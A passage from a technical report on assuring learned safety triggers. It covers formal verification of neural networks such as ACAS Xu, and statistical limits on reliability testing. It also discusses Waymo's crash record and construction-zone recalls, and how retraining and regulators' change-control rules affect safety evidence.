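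Trained networks are often easier than this worst case, because within a given region many of their units stay on one side of zero, as both did in the fault example. Most leading verifiers exploit this with a method called branch and bound:

1. Search for a counterexample by adjusting an input step by step towards a bad output.
2. If the search fails, compute bounds on the output for the whole region.
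3. If the bounds do not prove the property, split the region in two, either by cutting the range of an input or by separating the two cases of one undecided ReLU.
4. Compute new bounds for each part, discard the parts that are now proved, and split the rest again.

Better bounds mean fewer splits. Suppose the input z of an undecided ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

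max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the relay network, l is −0.4 and u is 0.4. The line gives h₁ ≤ 0.5(a − b) + 0.2 and h₂ ≤ 0.5(b − a) + 0.2. Adding these cancels the terms in a and b and leaves a score of at most 0.4, so one calculation replaces both cases. In a deep network, the slack from each line builds up from layer to layer, so the verifier still has to split into cases.

### ACAS Xu, a table turned into networks

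Researchers have tried these methods most often on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second).

The developers first calculated the advisories by an optimisation method called dynamic programming and stored the results in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a version that covers 120 million situations. Seven quantities define each situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table stores a score for each of the five advisories in every situation, so it holds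 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 gigabytes. This was too large for certified avionics. Julian and colleagues thought a version under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. The best two advisories often had similar scores, so a small error could swap them. With an ordinary penalty for errors, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72% to 74% of the time. They then increased the penalty for errors that favoured the wrong advisory, and the figure rose to between 90% and 94%. In simulated encounters the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because it smoothed over the jumps between the table's grid points. A disagreement with the table is therefore not always a mistake, so the table cannot serve as an exact specification for the network.

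A later version uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, six layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, which makes about 13,300 parameters. Together they contain about 600,000 numbers, a thousandth as many as the table.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with their verifier, Reluplex. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent with the ReLU function, and corrects them as it searches. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after five corrections have failed to resolve the inconsistency.

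In these networks the advisory with the lowest score wins. The table gives seven of the ten properties.

| Property | Situation | What the network should do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| 2 | Similar to property 1 | Never rank "clear of conflict" last | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
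| 3 and 4 | Intruder directly ahead | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks each |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | No answer in time |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Advise "clear of conflict" or weak left | Violated by the 1 network tested |

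Katz and colleagues tested each of the other three properties on a single network, and all three held. The proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours and averaged 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 combinations.

The violation of property 8 revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. They decided that the networks' behaviour on property 2 was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

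### How far verifiers have come

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on shared problems with fixed time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. These problems include property 7 and the four networks for which Reluplex ran out of time on property 1. The tools proved 139 of the claims and refuted the other 47 by finding counterexamples.

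The whole main track had 3,373 problems, of which the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94%. The rate depends heavily on the kind of network and property:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Inputs that vary | Typical property | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Right advisory throughout a region | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | System stays safe from every allowed state | 12 of 12 |
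| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Estimate stays within limits near a recorded case | 62 of 62 |
| Image recognition (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label after small changes to an image | 160 of 200 |

Collins Aerospace contributed the networks that estimate the remaining life of parts, and has worked with EASA to study formal methods for learning assurance. Some of the properties to be proved about these networks concern monotonicity, for example whether the estimate moves in the right direction as wear readings change. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the image problems and left out those that a simpler method could prove, so 80% is not the share of all images on which a proof would succeed.

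The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but its size is a poor guide to what people can prove, because some of the properties allow changes to only a single pixel. A network with 13,000 parameters can be harder to verify over a large region of inputs than a huge network over a very small one.

### The same networks in flight

The ACAS Xu properties are "open-loop", meaning they concern one output at a time, but a collision results from a sequence of outputs. The system gives an advisory, the aircraft turns, and a second later the system gives another for the new situation. Property 3 requires the network to command a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Suppose it commands a strong left turn, then a strong right turn, then another left. Every output satisfies the property, but the aircraft weaves along its original course into the intruder.

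Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop of networks and aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. They defined a near mid-air collision as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation. They then worked backwards from every such collision in one-second steps to see whether the aircraft could have started more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart.

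Rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before feeding them to the networks made the search finite. The first grid divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups. The computer could then run the networks on each rounded situation instead of analyzing their ReLUs.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, and the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but it was too late. In a more worrying encounter, the intruder approached from behind, and the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

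Bak and Tran then proved the rounded system safe for a narrower range of aircraft speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than an airliner normally cruises. The full range starts at 100 feet per second. Using the original networks, they found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation would probably have missed some of these failures. Developers had previously used 1.5 million simulated encounters to evaluate the system. In encounters where the vertical separation was changing, Bak and Tran found an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million simulations, so at least 93% of batches that size would contain no collision.

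The result doesn't show that aircraft would be safer without ACAS Xu, since a system can prevent many collisions and cause a few new ones. It also concerns an early prototype. Bak and Tran don't report testing the original table on the same encounters, so the failures may not all come from compressing the table into networks. For example, a late turn against a fast intruder might result from the system's limited range.

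The successful proof checks for collisions only once a second, so it could miss one that occurs between checks. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

In principle, the closed-loop problem can be solved by including the aircraft in the proof. The VNN-COMP problems on safety certificates do this by building the motion of the controlled system into the network being tested, though they have at most six inputs. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a separate closed-loop verification competition with four participating tools. Written rules also need closed-loop analysis. In 2003, the distance relays in Ohio each followed their rule, and the failure became visible only when one trip pushed load onto the next line.

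### Writing the property

A proof is only as useful as the property someone writes. Writing one was fairly easy for ACAS Xu because "the intruder is straight ahead" is a range of angles, but "hostile missile" and "fault" are not ranges of any input. To prove that a learned relay trips on every fault, an engineer would have to describe exactly which waveforms faults can produce. That description could itself serve as the trigger, so there would be little reason to train a network unless the description was too large or slow to use, as the ACAS Xu table was.

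Proving a partial property can still rule out a particular disaster. The manufacturer of the spoiler network could try to prove that the panels never rise while the radio altimeter reads more than 20 feet and the wheels are not turning, whatever the accelerometers show. Stating this property doesn't require a definition of touchdown. The proof would be difficult because it would have to cover every pattern of accelerometer readings, not just those near a recorded landing. A written rule outside the network could enforce the condition directly.

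Partial properties protect only against failures that someone has foreseen. Engineers might have proved that a learned version of Patriot's classifier never labels an aircraft as a missile if the aircraft answers the IFF challenge. The proof could have been correct, and the battery could still have fired on the Tornado, which did not answer.

For camera images, researchers have tried using a second network to define the inputs. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, a network generates road images with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether another network estimates that distance correctly. Only five numbers control the image, and the best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. This replaces arbitrary changes to pixels with a meaningful property, but the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include a vehicle half hidden by snow.

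When a network violates a property, either the network or the property may be wrong. The ACAS Xu developers had a plausible reason to accept the violations of property 2, but a manufacturer under pressure could drop any property that its network failed. An authority should therefore agree on the properties before the results are known and ask for a written justification for every later change.

### Proofs about small regions

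When nobody can describe the whole class of dangerous inputs, engineers often prove local robustness instead. They choose an input x, such as one recorded waveform, and prove that every input within a small distance δ gets the same label:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever every |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ

Katz and colleagues checked whether small input changes could alter the advisory at five points of one ACAS Xu network. At three of them, changes of up to 0.1 in every input left the advisory the same. At another, a change of 0.05 could alter the advisory, but one of 0.025 could not.

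Such regions cover very little of the input space. If five inputs each run from 0 to 1, a region that extends 0.1 to each side of a point covers 0.2^5 of the space, or 0.03%, so covering all of it would take 3,125 regions. With 50 inputs it would take about 9 × 10^34. A robustness proof also does not show that the original label was right. If a network mistakes a dimmer for an arc, the proof shows that it would make the same mistake for every similar dimmer.

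The best reply is to prove properties over large regions wherever the inputs are few and meaningful, as researchers have done for ACAS Xu. For images and waveforms, developers can train networks in a way that makes robustness easier to prove, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, labelled 84% of test images correctly. On 66% of the images, it was both correct and provably robust to pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

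A network that gives more than one label cannot be robust at every input, because it must have a boundary where a tiny change switches the label. Katz and colleagues therefore also defined a global version of robustness, which limits how far the scores can move when the inputs change slightly. Checking it requires analysing two copies of the network at once, which in 2017 they could do only for small networks.

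### Rounding in the installed hardware

Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the installed network rounds its numbers to a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same terms in different orders can therefore produce different scores from the same network.

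Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the competition's results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of wrong answers (or missing counterexamples) rose from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA and from 0 to 19 for the verifier NNV. For 2026 the organisers standardised the software used to check counterexamples, which makes the scoring repeatable but doesn't show whether a network will satisfy the property on a different computer.

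Engineers can deal with most of the rounding problem by proving a stronger property than they need. The relay network's score never exceeds 0.4 in the healthy region, and the relay trips at 0.5. If engineers can show that rounding changes the score by less than 0.1 on the installed processor, the relay still cannot trip in that region. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, can also account for rounding in their own calculations. Where developers have stored the parameters with fewer digits to fit them into an avionics unit, they should verify the converted network, not the one they trained.

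Bak and Tran's method suggests another solution. If the installed system rounds its inputs to a grid, it behaves like a very large table, and engineers can run the real network on the real processor for every entry that matters. The developers of ACAS Xu replaced a table with networks to save space, and rounding would keep that saving because the table would not have to be stored. But the number of entries grows so fast with the number of inputs that this testing is practical for five inputs and infeasible for a long waveform.

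### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a program, so it may contain mistakes. Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes the error. A false proof is more dangerous because it looks correct until someone finds an input that contradicts it. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee Reluplex's results because it used rounded arithmetic.

In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, a new tool, accounted for 955 of the 1,135 such cases, and its developer attributed its poor performance partly to a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. The totals don't show how many of the other 180 were false proofs. The winner had one recorded error, and the second- and third-placed tools had none.

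Competition organisers check verifiers for false proofs by giving them problems whose answers are already known. One set encodes logic puzzles as ReLU networks, much as in the proof of NP-completeness, with 50 puzzles that have a solution and 50 that don't. Another hides counterexamples where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. Running several verifiers on the same property also helps catch false proofs, but less than it seems, because many use similar methods for computing bounds.

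A stronger safeguard is to make the verifier write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. For the relay network, the proof would list the two cases and the bound of 0.4 in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right, regardless of how the verifier found the proof. A proof with tens of thousands of splits can be very long, and researchers are working on shortening such proofs, for example in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026). Ladner and colleagues still describe compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, so an authority cannot yet assume that a verifier's answer comes with a proof.

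### Cheaper proofs for written code

The human work needed for machine-checked proofs of conventional programs is falling, because AI models can now write some of the proofs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark reported that AI models had written formally proved code for 27% of tasks in the language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and he expected rapid improvement.

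A manufacturer could use the same methods to prove that the original spoiler program raises the panels exactly when all three conditions of its rule are true. Such a proof is stronger than MC/DC testing, which left four of the eight combinations untried. The manufacturer cannot prove an equivalent statement about the spoiler network, because nobody has written down exactly which readings count as a touchdown.

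Easier proof therefore increases the advantage of written triggers over learned ones, but only in showing that a device carries out its specification. It adds little evidence that the specification is right, and the weakness of Patriot's missile criteria lay in the specification.

Network verification also gets some of the benefit. Two researchers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to build Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. Easier proofs can also help engineers verify the ordinary code around a network, such as the program that multiplies its parameters or the one that checks a verifier's proof. But if "fault" has not been defined, more computing power and better tools cannot supply the definition.

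A more radical response is not to install the network at all. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark also argued against assuming that powerful neural networks must themselves go into service. For a relay, developers might train a network on recorded faults, study which features of the waveform it relies on, write those features into a rule, and prove that the rule is implemented correctly. If the rule performed nearly as well as the network, the manufacturer would have a strong reason to certify the rule instead. A much worse result would mean the network was using something that people still could not write down, and the manufacturer would need other evidence that the network was safe.

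## Testing and operating records: how much is needed and what an update does to them

A manufacturer that can neither list a network's rule nor prove it correct can still run the network for a long time and count its mistakes. This method works the same way for learned and written triggers because it doesn't depend on readable logic. However, showing that a trigger meets a strict safety target requires a lot of running time.

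### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a trigger fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is

e^(−λT)

A tester wants to show that λ is below some limit p. If the true rate were p or higher, the trigger would get through T hours without a failure with a probability of at most e^(−pT). This falls to 5% when

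T = ln(20) / p ≈ 3/p

Engineers call this 95% confidence, which means that a trigger too dangerous to accept would pass such a test at most one time in 20. That is different from a 95% chance that the trigger is good enough.

Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, or four months. Showing that it meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours, takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. If one failure occurs, the required hours rise from 3/p to about 4.7/p, where p is the maximum allowed failure rate per hour.

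Two papers from 1993 made this argument about conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that at the permitted rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours, so the fleet's whole working life would provide only a thirtieth of the hours the test requires.

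Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to observe one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would occur after an average of 114 years.

Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed faults as they found them. Butler and Finelli used data from an experimental program whose chance of failing on each input fell to 0.08% after programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

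Aviation therefore relies on careful development, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this could justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours either. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, they put its chance of success in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten projects.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out. This limit is the same for written and learned triggers. A written trigger has an advantage only because people can also read it. Readers can find faults that would take centuries to appear in a test, although no one can turn their reading into a failure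 rate.

### How far earlier evidence can shorten the test

The 3/p calculation leaves out everything the tester knew beforehand. Bayesian methods include this knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating those probabilities as results come in. But an assessor must choose a complete set of starting probabilities, most of which nobody can justify, and these guesses can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures.

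Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. The method then searches all the starting distributions that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable answer. After n failure-free miles, the worst case is roughly a system that either just meets its goal ε, with probability θ, or is just worse than the limit p. The assessor's confidence that the rate is below p is then at least

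θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this to 95% gives the length of the test:

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and the classical method requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show that a car is at least as safe. If the developer has good reason to be 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than those drivers, the requirement falls to 69 million miles. If the developer is only 10% sure, it rises to 476 million.

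This is a sound reply to the 1993 papers where the target is moderate, but it helps less with aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. An assessor who was 90% sure before testing that the failure rate was a hundred times lower than that limit would still need about 755 million failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence that the system meets it. An assessor who was already 95% sure would need no test hours. The method also never supports a claim stricter than ε, the rate the assessor believed in before testing, however long the test.

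The conservative Bayesian calculation can require many more miles after a fatality than an ordinary one. To support a limit of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles after one fatality, an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with every rate equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles. The conservative calculation requires 3.88 billion, even with the strong starting belief.

For a learned trigger, the main difficulty is justifying θ, the prior confidence. In conventional engineering, θ would be based on verified requirements, readable code and the record of similar products, but much of this evidence is missing for a network. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simpler safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. The prior confidence is then in the subsystem rather than the network.

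### Triggers that rarely have to act

Hours are the wrong unit for a missed trip if the trigger seldom has to act. An emergency shutdown system may watch a nuclear reactor for years before it is needed. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring such a system by its probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion on which it ought to act. If p is the limit on that probability, the number of demands it must handle without a failure is

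n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is again close to 3/p. A limit of one failure in 10,000 demands requires 29,956 successes.

Suppose the reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year. A rate of one missed shutdown in 10,000 demands then means one every 10,000 years on average, and a tester who waited for real demands would need about 30,000 years to check it. A tester can instead simulate the 29,956 demands one after another, which takes about three weeks at a minute each.

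Butler and Finelli found the same effect. At a tenth of a second per test input, their system would need more than a million years of testing if it received ten inputs a second in use, but only 16 days if it received one a month. They warned that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone also has to work out whether each answer was right.

The simulated demands must resemble real ones and occur in realistic proportions. They should also be independent. A tester who makes 30,000 demands by slightly altering 50 recorded accidents has fewer than 30,000 independent pieces of evidence, because a network that mishandles one accident will probably mishandle its variants too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), which covers nuclear protection systems, extends the conservative method to cases where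 assessors doubt that their test results are independent.

False trips can be frequent even when real demands are rare. The spoiler network has to act once per flight, so checking a limit of one missed deployment in 100,000 landings would take about 300,000 recorded or simulated landings. But it could wrongly raise the panels at any moment in the air, and the limit for that is one in a billion hours. The manufacturer could realistically complete the test for missed trips but not the one for false trips.

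The operating log therefore has to record false interventions and missed ones separately. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false interventions and two missed ones. They found that a log recording only "four failures" can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

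As with the accuracy scores for relays, the total can hide missed trips. If only ten of the 50,000 situations called for an intervention, the monitor missed two of them despite being right 99.99% of the time.

Classifying each decision can be hard because the trigger changes what happens next. If the car brakes and nothing goes wrong, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in simulation, and Salako and Muhammad note that the answer depends on the simulation's model. The same problem arises when an air-defence battery destroys a target that nobody can identify afterwards.

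### Waymo's 271 million miles

The best operating record of a largely learned system comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars decide to brake, swerve or proceed without a person's approval, though they are not triggers in the narrow sense. Through June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. By the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

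| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Approximate number of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 |

With 183 injury crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, and chance cannot explain the gap between that and 3.77. Even for the most serious crashes, of which there were only three, the upper limit of the interval is about 0.032 per million miles, less than a sixth of the human rate for such crashes.

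The comparison with human drivers is less certain than the count. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises the number of human injury crashes to allow for those not reported to the police, but it does not adjust for the time of day. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of about 50 million miles. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, a smaller reduction than Waymo's but still a large one.

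The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It had 88 injury crashes in front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, compared with 169 expected, and the car in front can do little to avoid many collisions of this type.

Waymo's record is convincing because human drivers crash fairly often, so a comparison with them does not require ultra-high reliability. Drawing conclusions about deaths is harder. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries, but even 271.3 million miles without a death would only support an upper limit of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the 2013 rate for human drivers. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the record amounts to about 13.6 million hours. For a kind of failure that had never occurred, it would support an upper limit of about one in 4.5 million hours.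 Supporting aviation's limit would take about 60 billion miles, or 221 times as much driving.

The record also covers only particular places. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The figures provide little evidence about any road type or season that contributed few of the miles.

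### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. The following spring, several cars drove past ramp closures into construction zones, and the company paused its freeway service nationwide. A recall followed in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo began gradually restoring the service in late July.

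*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars then entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said cars had continued to enter construction zones despite the earlier corrections. Waymo again paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, but its cars continued to operate on city streets.

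Two more recalls followed within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. One of the two still had no fix at the end of November.

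Waymo said that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They therefore could not appear in its crash statistics, which exclude errors that cause no harm. The Army's operational tests of Patriot had given a similar warning before anyone died.

Miles are also a poor denominator for these errors, because the system faces a demand only when it meets a closed lane, and most miles have none. If the cars had met 1,000 closures and driven into ten, they would have failed on 1% of demands, but the rate per mile would still be only ten in 271 million. To show that the error rate is below one in 1,000 closures, a regulator would need about 3,000 closures handled without error, which the company could stage on a test track or look for in its logs.

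Waymo's cars probably injured far fewer people than human drivers would have, even though they had a specific fault that made freeway work zones dangerous. A total crash rate can justify the service as a whole, but an authority approving one trigger needs the rate for the situation where that trigger has to act.

### What retraining does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Waymo's cars changed repeatedly while the miles accumulated, and Bryan Reimer of MIT told Fortune that this makes firm conclusions difficult. Waymo decides whether each new release is safe enough through a separate safety case, a structured argument supported by test results, rather than relying on total mileage. It uses the crash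 record afterwards to check that the process works.

An engineer can trace the effects of changing a written rule. After the owner of the imaginary distance relay shortened its reach, every fault inside the new circle would still cause a trip, so most of the old test results remained useful.

Retraining offers no such guarantee. Suppose the spoiler network performs badly in crosswinds and engineers train it further on crosswind landings. This adjusts parameters that the network also uses for landings in still air, because nobody has assigned separate parameters to the two conditions. The scores on calm landings may change slightly, or a few may cross the 0.5 threshold.

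Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip". *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2021) found negative flips in image classifiers even when the new model was more accurate overall. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) tested updates on three high-stakes classification tasks, including predicting which hospital patients would die, and found that standard training did not produce updates compatible with what users had learned about the old model. A doctor who has learned when to trust a model can be misled by a better one that makes mistakes on cases the old one got right, and so could a Patriot operator.

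Average accuracy can hide new failures introduced by an update. Suppose an old network makes 2,000 errors on 100,000 recorded landings, and its replacement corrects 1,600 of them but adds 600 new ones. The total falls by half, to 1,000, but some of the 600 new errors may be worse than those the update removed.

Both groups of researchers proposed training methods that penalise such errors in the new model. These methods reduce the number of flips but do not guarantee that none remain. The manufacturer can also replay its archive through both networks and have people examine every disagreement. This is a good test, but the zero-failure bound also applies to it. If they find no new error in 300,000 independent landings, the rate of new errors is below about one in 100,000 landings, with 95% confidence.

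Littlewood and Strigini warned that even in conventional software, an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible loss of reliability from a bad fix is "unbounded". They thought that only a long failure-free run afterwards could restore full confidence. But when a written rule changes, an engineer can use traceability to work out beforehand which tests the change could affect, whereas retraining a learned policy can affect them all.

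Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence still counts after an update. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The developer replaces it with version B and has some confidence, φ, that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further fatality-free miles needed for B |
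|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires more than a quarter as many miles as the original test. At 80%, version B needs well over twice as many miles as version A did. This is because the strong starting belief in the engineering goal applied to A, while the assessor knows only that B is probably no worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) found that when an unchanged system moves to a new setting, evidence from the old setting gives a useful gain in confidence, but the gain levels off as the evidence grows. The paper's framework does not yet cover software updates.

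A developer who updates a model every month would never finish a year-long test of any one version. The developer can either delay the update, which leaves known faults in service, or release it on weaker evidence. Waymo faced this pressure with its construction-zone fault, since leaving the software unchanged was not safe either.

### Approving a change before or after it is made

Aviation has not settled how to handle this. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that retraining can improve a model but raises new certification questions. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reviewed existing frameworks and found that practical guidance for the operating phase is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. Two American rules from other fields are more definite.

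The January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires further verification and testing when a system changes after its initial operational tests, to make sure the change has not degraded critical safety features. Developers must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version. These should identify new operating states and changes in how the system moves between states. Each new or revised state needs its own testing.

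This suits a written control program, which has a countable set of modes. It would catch a change that allowed Patriot to enter automatic mode in a new way. However, retraining a target classifier might change which aircraft it labels as missiles without changing any mode or transition. The regression tests would detect that only if they included one of those aircraft.

The directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially. That is difficult to judge when a small change in the parameters can alter behaviour in a few important cases. Systems that defend staffed bases against sudden or mass attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from this review, so a Patriot battery would often not need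 one, though the testing requirements would still apply.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's final guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

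An automated defibrillator is a medical trigger of the kind this report covers, since it analyses a heart rhythm and decides whether a shock is appropriate. Its maker might plan to retrain the classifier on recordings from a new type of electrode. The protocol could require the new version to recognise all 299 fresh recordings of rhythms that need a shock, which would show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of such rhythms. It could set a separate limit on how often the new version calls for a shock when the rhythm must not receive one. If the new version failed either test, the maker would not release it.

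The FDA's approach has a clear advantage for learned systems because the manufacturer commits to a test before knowing the result. It also gives the manufacturer a lawful way to correct faults quickly. But its protection depends on the acceptance test, and a few hundred or a few thousand recordings can only bound fairly common errors. If a spoiler network is limited to one false trip in a billion hours, no retrained version could complete an acceptance test for that limit. A plan could still cover harmless changes around the network, or changes whose effects engineers can bound by proof.

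### Naming the learned criterion after an accident

An update should correct the cause of a failure, so someone first has to find the cause. The RAF board could name the missile criteria that the Tornado had met and suggest narrower ones. Whether an investigator could do the same for a network depends on how well people can interpret what it has learned.

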